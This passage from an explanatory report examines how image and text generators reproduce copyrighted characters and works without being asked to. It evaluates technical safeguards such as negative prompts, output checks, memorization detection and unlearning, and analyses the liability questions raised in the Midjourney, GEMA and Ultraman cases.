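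All of these experiments assume that the character to exclude is already known. The researchers chose a target for each prompt and put the correct name in the negative prompt. A service that receives "videogame, plumber" would first have to identify Mario as the likely result. He and colleagues state this assumption and offer their two classifiers as evidence that such detection is feasible. But the language-model version, as they tested it, detects only whether a prompt resembles some character, and a negative prompt has to name the character. The database version could supply the name of the closest match, but only for characters that somebody had added.

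A service could avoid the need for detection by listing every famous name as an exclusion in every request, but the text encoders of Stable Diffusion models accept only 77 tokens, enough for a few dozen names at most. The exclusions would also spoil requests from people with a license to use a character.

Mistakes do less harm with a negative prompt than with a refusal. If a classifier wrongly flags a request for a lighthouse keeper as likely to produce Popeye, the service excludes Popeye and the user probably notices nothing. The classifier could therefore be useful even with dozens of false alarms for each correct one.

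Combining rewriting with negative prompts also worked on the other image models. Stable Diffusion XL went from 33 characters to 1.67, DeepFloyd IF from 33.67 to 2, and PixArt-α from 24.67 to 4.67. On the video generator VideoFusion, the count fell from 28.33 to 11.33, a 60 percent reduction, compared with 81 to 95 percent on the image models. He et al. don't explain the gap. Checking three frames per video may have given the judge more chances to recognize a character, and one model isn't enough to show that video is harder in general.

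### What services say they block

As of March 2026, developers typically described their safeguards for protected characters only in outline, without disclosing how they worked. Hoag and colleagues report that Google's guidelines for Imagen mention filtering both prompts and images for celebrities. OpenAI's document on DALL·E 3 lists five safeguards but specifically mentions intellectual property only when describing prompt rewriting.

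OpenAI's newer documents describe several layers of checks. According to the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers refuse requests that violate OpenAI's policies before they reach the image model. A second model then checks any pictures the user supplied and the finished image. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI described classifiers that examined prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. The system blocked flagged prompts before generating anything.

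Company policy determines what such classifiers block, and OpenAI changed its policy on characters within days of releasing Sora 2. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) dates the release to September 30, 2025, and mentions a user's video that put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, reports that under the original rule, studios and artists had to file takedown requests or ask OpenAI to block their characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, objected that OpenAI, not the characters' owners, was responsible for preventing infringement.

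Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a switch to an opt-in system, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters" and said they could choose not to allow their characters at all. He compared this to the app's existing rule that real people must consent to the use of their likenesses.

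OpenAI later described related rules for sound and for real people. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the company blocked audio prompts intended to imitate living artists or existing works and honored takedown requests. OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* that it took measures to block depictions of public figures, except through a feature that let people share their own likeness. The document uses "characters" to mean these likenesses.

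The rule about audio prompts refers to the user's intention, so it is poorly suited to unrequested reproduction. A person who asks for a cheerful song about summer and receives a known melody didn't intend to imitate anything, so a classifier that looks for intent to imitate should let the prompt through.

Switching to opt-in also makes the classifier's task harder. Under an opt-out rule, the service needs to recognize only the characters whose owners have objected, much as InGuard recognizes its five. Opt-in requires it to recognize every protected character whose owner has not given permission, including obscure ones that are in no database. The service can't tell from a generic prompt whose permission to look up, and it may not find out which character is involved until it has generated the picture.

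## Output checks and changes to the model

Even if a service can't tell from a generic prompt which character its model will produce, an output check can inspect the finished image or text before the user sees it. Other safeguards check for signs of memorization during generation or change what the model has learned. None of these methods relies on a telltale word in the prompt, but many still require somebody to decide in advance which works to protect.

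### Checking the finished image

The simplest output check compares a new image with stored copies of protected pictures. A copy-detection network such as SSCD turns each picture into a vector, and the service rejects an image whose vector is too close to a stored one.

This works well for near-copies of whole pictures. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captions known to return a training picture almost exactly. The outputs had an average similarity of 0.90 to their source, compared with 0.17 for other training captions, so a threshold of 0.7 easily separates the two groups. But they also found that SSCD did not measure template copying properly, because part of the picture changes. Yarkoni and colleagues found that a method that compares edges often missed product photographs that people could plainly see were copied. A drawing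 of Mario in a new pose may also not closely match any stored picture.

A recognition model can handle new poses because it detects the character rather than a particular picture. Its task is also easier than that of a classifier that uses only the prompt, because a picture of Mario is unambiguous even if the prompt was just "videogame, plumber". The automatic judges in the CopyCat and Sony studies were recognition models, and they made many mistakes. Such models also can't identify characters they weren't trained to recognize, and an obscure photograph like the hypothetical otter would pass unless somebody had supplied a copy for comparison.

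False alarms do less harm here than in a prompt filter, because the service can generate another image instead of refusing the request. If each image passes the check with probability $a$, the service must generate $1/a$ images on average to get one that passes. A check that wrongly rejects one harmless image in ten therefore adds only about 11 percent to the number of images generated. But if a prompt produces Mario 99.9 percent of the time, the service would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get an image without Mario.

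In that case the rejected image is still useful because it shows which character to exclude. The experiments with negative prompts relied on the service already having the character's name. An output check could supply that name for a second attempt, though He and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Blocking exact matches in text

For text, a service can store every run of $n$ consecutive tokens from a set of protected documents. Before adding a token to an answer, the service checks whether that token would complete a stored run and, if so, picks a different one.

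The choice of $n$ matters. A small $n$ blocks stock phrases that nobody owns, while a large $n$ misses short works such as song lyrics. No value of $n$ stops near-verbatim copying, because changing one token in every $n$ is enough to avoid an exact match. The share of the passage that can stay the same is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n=50$, a passage could pass the filter with 98 percent of its tokens unchanged.

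Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but models still revealed memorized text in slightly different form. Small changes to the prompt made this easy, and in some cases the original prompt was enough. The language models of 2022 are out of date, but the weakness comes from how the filter defines a match and doesn't depend on the model.

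An exact-match filter can also make unrequested copying harder to notice. A user who searches the web for a sentence copied word for word has a good chance of finding its source. If the filter has replaced a word, a search for the exact sentence may find nothing, even though the passage may still be similar enough to infringe. In the CopyBench tests, blocking exact matches did almost nothing to stop models from reusing a novel's characters.

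### Choosing the most generic of several images

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, propose a check that needs no stored pictures. Copyright gives stronger protection to distinctive expression than to standard features of a genre, so they have the service generate several images and show the user the least distinctive one. They measure how unusual an image $y_i$ is by its average distance from the other images in the batch:

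$$O(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, and $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP vectors. For the prompt "a mustachioed character", most outputs would share little with Mario besides the moustache. An image with his cap, overalls and large blue eyes would be far from the rest, so the service would discard it.

The method assumes that the protected character is rare among the outputs. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that this assumption fails for "an Italian plumber", a prompt so closely tied to Mario that typical outputs resemble him. Choosing the most typical image then makes a resemblance more likely.

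Mario doesn't even have to be in the majority. Suppose that two pictures of Mario are 0.1 apart, two other plumbers are 0.4 apart because their designs vary, and Mario is 0.5 from any other plumber. If a share $s$ of the images show Mario, the average distances are

$$O_{\text{Mario}}=0.1s+0.5(1-s),\qquad O_{\text{other}}=0.5s+0.4(1-s)$$

Mario has the lower score once $s$ exceeds 20 percent. The distances are invented, and in a real batch another plumber might be more typical than average. But the example shows that the method favors whatever the generator draws most consistently, and a famous character has a very consistent design.

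To avoid this problem, Chiba-Okabe and Su combined the method with prompt rewriting. In their system, PREGen, a language model rewrites the request and then writes 20 variations of the rewritten prompt. PREGen generates one image from each variation, using the character's name and five associated keywords as a negative prompt, and returns the most typical image. The table shows how many of the 50 CopyCat characters appeared, averaged over three runs. "Standard method" means a single rewritten prompt with the same kind of negative prompt.

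| Generator and original prompt | No safeguard | Standard method | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, 50-word description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α, 50-word description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 50-word description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

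When prompts used character names, PREGen reduced the number of images showing the characters from 32 with the standard method to 14, out of 450 across the three generators. When prompts used descriptions, the standard method had already prevented most of the characters from appearing, and PREGen reduced the total from 9 to 3. The counts without a safeguard differ from those in the original CopyCat study, which used a different judge and longer descriptions, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

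PREGen also assumes that something has already identified the character to exclude. Its test prompts are long descriptions, unlike "an Italian plumber", for which choosing the most typical image failed. The results therefore don't show how PREGen would handle the short generic prompts that matter most for unrequested reproduction.

PREGen's main drawback is that it generates 20 images for each one the user receives, although Chiba-Okabe and Su report that ten gave results comparable to or better than the standard method. The images also match the user's full description less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1 for this match, Playground v2.5 scored 0.82 without a safeguard, 0.73 with the standard method and 0.69 with PREGen. Harmless requests would be affected too unless the service first identified which requests needed protection. Chiba-Okabe and Su add that always choosing the typical image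 could reinforce stereotypes, for example if most of the doctors a model generates are men.

### Signs of memorization during generation

A diffusion model can give some warning of a copy before the image is finished. At each step, classifier-free guidance already calculates one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it. Their average difference over the $T$ steps measures how strongly the prompt affects the picture:

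$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big\|$$

An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, so the network also relies on the shapes already emerging from the noise. If the prompt is tied to one memorized picture, the network moves the image toward that picture regardless of the noise, and the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) credits earlier researchers with linking this difference to memorization and using it to find the words responsible.

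The signal is weaker when the model has memorized only part of a picture. If the prompt's effect is five times the normal level in a fifth of the image and normal elsewhere, the average over the whole image is only 1.8 times normal. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) located the memorized part using cross-attention, the mechanism that links regions of the picture to tokens in the prompt. In the last denoising step, memorized regions attend much more strongly to the final token than other regions do. A detector can use this "bright ending" to check only the regions where copying is likely.

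Yarkoni and colleagues tested a later detector of this kind, BE-PRSS, on their product templates. They put "Abstract Art" before each product phrase, generated three images per prompt and labeled the copies by hand. At its default threshold, the detector classified 59.5 percent of the images correctly. It flagged 72.2 percent of the copies, and 52.0 percent of the images it flagged were copies.

Those three figures imply that about 43 percent of the images were copies and that the detector wrongly flagged about half of the rest. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 57 percent of the time, so this one was barely more accurate. A different threshold would change the balance between missed copies and false alarms, but Yarkoni and colleagues tried only the default.

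BE-PRSS also tries to prevent copying by searching among variations of the prompt. Yarkoni and colleagues applied it to the 43 phrases that had produced templates, with 25 variations of each. The number of phrases that produced a template in at least one of three images fell from 28 to 22. With so few images per phrase, some of that difference may be due to chance. Some of the new images no longer showed the product the user had asked for.

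Yarkoni and colleagues think the method failed because it searches for a safer wording of one risky prompt. Several product phrases can lead to the same template, and one phrase can lead to several templates. A variation that still contains "beach towel" may retain the part of the prompt that causes the copying.

### Changing what the model learns

Removing duplicates before training is the least intrusive of these safeguards. The developer doesn't need to know which pictures are protected, and users lose nothing when they make a request. In Stable Diffusion 2, removing duplicates made exact copies of whole pictures rare. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that newer developers also curate their data more carefully, and that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is still the only generator with a large public list of captions known to cause copying.

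Deduplication is much less effective against templates and characters. Yarkoni and colleagues confirmed that existing duplicate detectors had not flagged many variants of the same product photograph. A developer could compare parts of pictures instead, but two drawings of Mario may have no part that matches exactly. To discard every picture of him, the developer would have to recognize them all, and would also lose whatever else the model could learn from them.

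Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, try to keep such pictures while preventing the model from learning their protected features. Their method, selective learning, gives each sensitive picture two captions. For a picture of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, the main caption is "a panda doing kung fu", and the forbidden caption describes his shorts, ears and fur. The program calculates the weight change that each caption would cause, $g_{\text{main}}$ and $g_{\text{feat}}$, and subtracts the part of the main change that points in the forbidden direction:

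$$g_\perp=g_{\text{main}}-\lambda\,(u\cdot g_{\text{main}})\,u,\qquad u=\frac{g_{\text{feat}}}{\|g_{\text{feat}}\|}$$

$u$ is the forbidden direction scaled to length 1, and the dot product $u\cdot g_{\text{main}}$ measures how far the main change points along it. With $\lambda=1$, the subtraction removes that part of the change completely. The program then rescales the change to its original length and uses it to update the model.

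This targets the cause of unrequested reproduction quite directly, because the main caption is in effect a generic prompt. Ordinary training would teach the model to associate "a panda doing kung fu" with Po, and the subtraction is supposed to break that link.

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz tested the method by fine-tuning a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on frames from animated videos and videos of people. They trained only small add-on layers, then prompted the model with the main captions and measured how similar the outputs were to the training frames.

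| Training frames | Trainable weights | Similarity, ordinary training | Similarity, selective learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (repeated for 80 frames) | 1.7 million | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 1.7 million | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 54.4 million | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 395 | 54.4 million | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 2,413 | 108.8 million | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Image quality and agreement with the main caption hardly changed. The reduction was largest in the tests with the most frames, which is encouraging, but even those tests were tiny compared with training a generator from scratch. Similarity to a training frame also doesn't show whether a viewer would recognize Po in a new pose.

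The paper describes its protection as provable, but the proof requires $\lambda=1$, which made training unstable. The experiments used $\lambda=0.1$, which leaves 90 percent of the unwanted component in place before rescaling. Even at $\lambda=1$, the proof that nothing accumulates over many steps assumes the forbidden direction is fixed, but in practice that direction changes with the picture and the model's weights.

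The method also depends on good forbidden captions. A language model writes them from the original video captions, so developers don't have to describe each character themselves. In one printed example, the forbidden caption describes a purple character with a hat and sword. It also includes the wooden floor, bookshelf and teapot from the main caption, so the program would suppress part of what it was meant to teach.

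### Erasing a picture or character from a finished model

Retraining a large generator is expensive, so many researchers have tried to edit finished models. Pruning methods search for the weights responsible for a memorized picture and set them to zero. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, trains the model further so that it stops producing a whole concept, such as a type of object or an artist's style.

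Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether these edits remove a picture from the model or only break its link to the original caption. They searched for encoded vectors, instead of words, that might make the image network reproduce the picture. The table gives the share of memorized pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 still reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

| Change to the model | Original caption | Inputs found by search |
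|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not reported |
| NeMo (pruning) | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 0% | 72% |
| ESD (concept erasure) | not reported | 98% |
| Concept Ablation (concept erasure) | not reported | 97% |
| SISS (removal of single pictures) | not reported | 39% |
| Further training of all weights | not reported | 2% |

The same search recovered none of the pictures the model had not memorized, so the recovered pictures came from the model's memory rather than from detail supplied by the search. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the memorized pictures but badly damaged the model's other images.

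Pruning assumes that each memorized picture depends on a small, fixed set of weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues found evidence against this. For one picture, all 100 searches from random starting points found an input that reproduced it, and these inputs were widely scattered. The model's internal activity differed about as much between these inputs as between inputs for entirely different pictures. The pruning methods also selected different weights depending on which input was used.

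Their own remedy adjusts all of the model's weights. They take the inputs that make the model reproduce a memorized picture and train it to generate images with similar content but different details instead. After five rounds of training, the model still reproduced only one heavily duplicated picture, and overall image quality did not suffer. The method requires a list of the memorized pictures, which is available for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not for most newer generators.

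For unrequested reproduction, the middle column is more relevant than the last one, because ordinary users can't type an arbitrary vector. By that standard, pruning worked fairly well. But the test used the exact captions, and Yarkoni and colleagues showed that several ordinary phrases can trigger the same template. The last column matters more when a developer publishes the weights or a court has to decide whether they contain a copy.

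Concept erasure did poorly in these tests partly because it was designed to remove whole concepts, and a developer who wants to stop a model from copying one photograph of a car still needs it to generate cars. Erasing a character is closer to the intended use, but Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that such methods fail because they work from a single prompt and variations of it. If so, a model with "Mario" erased could still generate him from "videogame, plumber". Successful erasure would also prevent users who have a license or another lawful reason from generating him.

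Alkhatib and colleagues question the usual goal of such edits, which is to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. CommonCanvas could draw SpongeBob SquarePants after training on openly licensed photographs, so a perfect match to a retrained model would not guarantee that a character is gone. They propose a standard based on outputs:

$$P_{\text{retain}}(\text{acceptable})\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad P_{\text{forget}}(\text{not acceptable})\ge\beta$$

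In this definition, an output is "acceptable" if it scores well enough against the correct answer. The edited model must therefore succeed on most of what it should retain and fail on most of what it should forget. Any combination of filters and training could meet this standard.

Someone still has to write the scoring rule in advance, which for characters means deciding how closely an output may resemble one. The guarantee also holds only if real requests resemble the test cases, so a test set of character names would give no assurance about generic prompts.

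### A mathematical limit on copying

Near access-freeness, which Cohen criticizes in his work on blameless users, also sets a standard for outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, require that, for every protected work $C$ and every possible output $y$ of the model $p$ on prompt $x$,

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)}\le k_x$$

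Here $\mathrm{safe}_C$ is the comparison model trained without $C$. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs substantially similar to $C$, a set they call $V_C$, gives the bound

$$p(V_C\mid x)\le 2^{k_x}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(V_C\mid x)$$

If the safe model would produce such an output once in a trillion attempts and $k_x$ is 10, the actual model does so at most about once in a billion.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impossible, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train one model on each half. For any work, one of the two models, $q_1$ or $q_2$, is then safe. They combine the models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output:

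$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $k_x$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$. Suppose the two models each output a different memorized text half the time and are otherwise identical. Each text has probability zero under the other model, so the combination never produces either one. In this case, $Z(x)$ is one half and $k_x$ is 1. If the two models almost never agree, $Z(x)$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees very little.

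A more practical version checks outputs and needs no list of protected works. The service generates an output with an ordinary model trained on all the data, and rejects it if that model gives it more than $2^k$ times the probability that either half-data model does. This requires three trained models, and the service has to try again after each rejection. If it accepts half of the outputs, it needs two attempts on average, and the guaranteed limit rises by 1. The check also rejects harmless outputs that depend on something found in only one half of the data.

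The approach works best for a work that appears only once in the training data. Mario would be in both halves, so both models would draw him, and so would their combination. If a work appears in $m$ items, splitting the data into $m+1$ parts ensures that at least one part lacks it, but a character in 10,000 pictures would require 10,001 parts. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related works before the split, such as by author. This is hard for a character who also appears in fan art and photographs of costumes. They also define a protected work as something about the size of one output, such as a single picture, which doesn't fit a character well.

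An output can infringe even if the bound is small, because courts decide whether that output copies a particular work, however unlikely it was. At one copy per million outputs, a service that generates a billion images would produce about 1,000 copies on average. The developer also can't claim independent creation, since the model was trained on the work. Vyas and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee that no infringement occurs in all settings, and they leave open whether courts would accept the comparison. Cohen's Dr. Seuss example showed that the bound can also be useless for a generic prompt.

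### What each method needs and what it costs

| Safeguard | What it needs in advance | Cost to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity check | Copies of the protected pictures | Occasional regeneration |
| Character recognition | A model that knows the characters | Occasional regeneration |
| Exact-match blocking | The protected texts | Altered quotations and, with short matches, stock phrases |
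| PREGen | The name of the likely character | About 20 images per request and less attention to detail |
| BE-PRSS | Access to the model's internal calculations | Many false alarms, and sometimes the wrong product |
| Deduplication | Only the training data | None when the user makes a request |
| Selective learning | A description of the protected features | Little in small tests |
| Concept erasure | A name or description of the concept | Loss of the concept for every user |
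| Further training against single pictures | A list of memorized pictures | No loss of quality measured |
| Near access-freeness | Which training items share a protected work | Repeated attempts and loss of rare material |

Deduplication and BE-PRSS don't need a list of protected works, but they target copies of particular training pictures, so they might protect an obscure photographer's work but would do little to stop a model from generating Mario. Recognition, PREGen and concept erasure can target Mario, but only after someone has identified him as a character to block. For the most famous characters, recognizing them in the output seems the most practical starting point, because listing them is feasible and fame makes a character more likely to appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

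The published results don't support a firmer ranking. Shi and colleagues list the lack of standardized evaluation as an open problem in the field, and some of these studies count recognized characters while others count product phrases or compute similarity scores. A fair comparison would test every safeguard on the same generator with the same short generic prompts, and measure how many harmless requests each one spoils.

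## Who is responsible for a copy the user did not request

Unintended copying can still infringe, so a generic prompt does not excuse the copy. But it can affect whether the copy is treated as made by the user who typed the prompt, the company that runs the service, or the company that trained the model. Midjourney and ChatGPT are each run by the company that trained the underlying model.

### The user, the service and the developer

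US law distinguishes direct infringement, making the copy oneself, from secondary liability for a copy somebody else made. *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports a ruling that secondary liability comes in two forms. Contributory liability depends on what the company intended. Vicarious liability depends on whether it could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Both require that somebody else, here the user, infringed directly.

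Direct infringement needs no intent, but courts require "volitional conduct", meaning the defendant's own act must have caused the copy. In the Cablevision case of 2008, a federal appeals court held that the customers of a remote video recorder made the recordings, not the cable company that owned the machines, because the customers picked the programs and pressed the button. The appeals court that covers California applied a similar requirement in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017).

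A service has a stronger argument that the user is responsible for a copy when the user types "Yoda with lightsaber" than when the user types "superhero fight scene" and gets Spider-Man. Both users trigger the copy, but the second did not choose the character. Justice Scalia's dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) distinguished a copy shop, whose customers bring in what they want copied, from a video-on-demand service, which also responds automatically to its customers but chooses which films to offer. A generator given a generic prompt looks more like the video service, because only the company had any say over which pictures went into the training set. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody at the company chose Spider-Man for that request. A court would have to decide whether selecting the training data is enough of a choice to make the company responsible.

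The best argument for holding the user responsible, that the copy would not exist without the prompt, is weak when the prompt contains none of the protected expression. But publishing the image is the user's own act, so someone who puts an unrequested image of Spider-Man in an advertisement can be a direct infringer even if the service made the original copy. Not knowing about the copying would at most reduce the damages. Terms of service that make users responsible, like Midjourney's, can determine whether the company or its customer pays, but they don't stop a copyright owner from suing the company.

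A developer is harder to hold liable when someone else runs the model. If a user downloads a model and runs it at home, no service is involved, and the developer takes no part in generating the image. The copyright owner can still sue over the copies the developer made for training, or argue that the weights are a copy. To hold the developer liable for the output, though, the owner would probably need a secondary liability claim, and in 2026 the Supreme Court made one kind of secondary claim much harder to win.

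### The generic prompts in the Midjourney complaints

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in California on June 11, 2025, and Warner Bros. followed on September 4. The court has since combined the two suits. Most of the studios' examples use prompts that name what the user wanted. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) shows 31 prompts beside the resulting images. Twenty-nine name a character, film or franchise, one is just "Pixar", the name of a studio, and the only generic one is "Superhero fight scene". Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) has 21 side-by-side examples that all name characters, and one generic prompt in its introduction.

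Disney and Universal also reprint eight of Marcus and Southen's test prompts that contain no character names. The table leaves out the technical settings at the end of some prompts.

| Where the prompt comes from | Prompt | Characters the studios identify |
|---|---|---|
| Disney and Universal | "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | "classic comic book superhero battle" | Superman, Batman, Flash |
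| Marcus and Southen | "animated toys" | *Toy Story* characters |
| Marcus and Southen | "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki, Elsa |
| Marcus and Southen | "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| Marcus and Southen | "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" | R2-D2, C-3PO |
| Marcus and Southen | "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" | Luke Skywalker |
| Marcus and Southen | "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" | Darth Vader, the Mandalorian |
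| Marcus and Southen | "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
| Marcus and Southen | "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |

Georgetown Law calls the prompts about light swords fairly specific and "animated toys" exceptionally generic. It says the models' ability to draw characters without being told to is perhaps the most damning part of the accusations. The last two prompts in the table also come close to identifying one particular cartoon. The two superhero prompts are better evidence of unrequested copying, because comic books contain hundreds of superheroes and an artist could easily invent another.

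To support their claim of direct infringement, the studios stress Midjourney's own choices. They compare the service to a vending machine and point out that Midjourney chose the works it trained on. They also say the images often contain costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt didn't specify. This is a good answer to the claim that the user made the copy, especially for generic prompts, where Midjourney's model supplied the whole character.

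Midjourney argued in its August 2025 answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit that any infringement was by the people who use its tool, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). It also invoked fair use. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reports that the company also argued that its terms forbid infringement and that producing an image similar to an existing work does not by itself prove infringement.

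Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes lawyers on whether a generator is more like a video recorder or like Grokster, a file-sharing service that the Supreme Court held could be liable for encouraging infringement. One of them, Randall McCarthy, notes that users may alter an image before using it, and says nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". That might help a user who discards the picture or changes it thoroughly, but it helps the service less, because the service has already made and delivered a copy. Midjourney's model also differs from a video recorder, which comes without any films in it, because the model could already draw Spider-Man before the user arrived.

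Midjourney told the court that it can't actively police its users. Warner Bros. alleges that when Midjourney launched its video feature, it refused to animate many pictures of the studio's characters, then removed the block and advertised "fewer blocked jobs". If so, the company could recognize characters in finished pictures.

### Why the Cox decision matters less for generic prompts

The studios' main claim is that Midjourney infringes directly. They also plead secondary liability in case the court finds that the subscribers made the copies. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed part of secondary liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a dispute over an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers, according to Mondaq's *How Courts Are Starting To Apply Cox*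 (2026), but the Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against it.

Knowing about infringement is no longer enough for contributory liability. *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026) describes the two remaining grounds: the company induced the infringement through specific acts, or it provided a service that is tailored to infringement or has no other commercially significant use. An image generator has many lawful uses, so the second ground looks unpromising for a claim against Midjourney's whole service.

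A claim against one part of a product may be more likely to succeed than a claim against the whole. Mondaq describes a suit in which authors accused the chipmaker NVIDIA of giving customers scripts built to download a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its software as a whole was a general tool, but the judge let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. A generic prompt seems to involve no comparable separate part, because it goes through the same software as every other request.

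In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claims without a trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation, notes that the same strategy had already worked for OpenAI. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarizes Midjourney's argument that a provider isn't liable merely because some users use its service to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement.

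The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Moreno, 2026). Their main evidence is Midjourney's Explore page, a public gallery of images made for other subscribers. The page shows the prompt behind each image, which the studios say encourages visitors to get similar results. Midjourney answered that the studios relied partly on third parties' conduct and that none of it amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

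Judge John Kronstadt heard the motion on November 23, 2026. Clough (2026) reports that he indicated at the hearing, without ruling, that he was inclined to let the studios pursue the encouragement theory, and questioned whether he could resolve the dispute about the gallery from the pleadings alone. If he ruled that way, the studios would still have to prove encouragement, because a judge deciding such a motion takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

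Even proving that a company encouraged users to copy characters would help little in cases of unrequested reproduction. A visitor who sees Iron Man in the gallery and then asks for him may have responded to encouragement, but a person who types "superhero fight scene" because they want a superhero fight has not responded to any invitation to copy Spider-Man. A visitor who reuses a generic prompt from the gallery after seeing which character it produced would be one exception.

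The vicarious claim doesn't depend on encouragement, and Lidgett (2026) describes Midjourney's motion as an attempt to remove only the contributory claims. The studios argue that Midjourney can control its output, since it already blocks nudity and violence, and that it profits from the characters because they attract subscribers. The control argument also applies to generic prompts, since the company can inspect every image, but the profit argument is weaker for them because a person who wanted an original superhero did not subscribe to get Spider-Man.

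A copyright owner therefore has the most to gain from a direct infringement claim when the prompt is generic, and *Cox* did not change the rules for such claims. The dispute over who made the copy may also depend on evidence the studios are only now obtaining. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on September 29, a magistrate judge approved an arrangement requiring Midjourney to copy the images and videos used to train versions 4 through 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Those files could show what share of the superheroes in the training data belongs to the studios.

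### Munich: a simple prompt does not make the user responsible

The Munich Regional Court addressed responsibility more directly in November 2025, in GEMA's case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that the user makes the output and should answer for it, because ChatGPT produces text only in response to prompts. The court rejected this argument. It reasoned that the models had the decisive influence on the output, because simple prompts had produced the lyrics and OpenAI operated the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data, and was responsible for the models' design and for the memorization.

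GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics by song title, so a user who typed the same prompts would have wanted what it returned. The court still did not treat the user as responsible for requesting them, because a title contains almost none of the text. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a generic prompt, which does not even identify the work. It might not apply to a user who pastes in most of a song and asks for the last line.

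The decision was not final when the court announced it, and OpenAI could appeal to the higher regional court. The decision rests on German and European law, which has no general fair use defense and does not use the American test of volitional conduct. A US court might find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

### Guangzhou: a service that did not train the model

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that generated images using a model developed by another company. The plaintiff held the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It had asked the site for images of Ultraman, some with changes such as long hair. The court found that the resulting images infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character.

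The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the plaintiff had asked for. Damages depend on fault under Chinese law, and the court found the operator careless because it had no complaint channel, didn't warn users about infringement and didn't label its images as AI-generated. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the operator had not trained the model, but still held the operator liable for the model's output.

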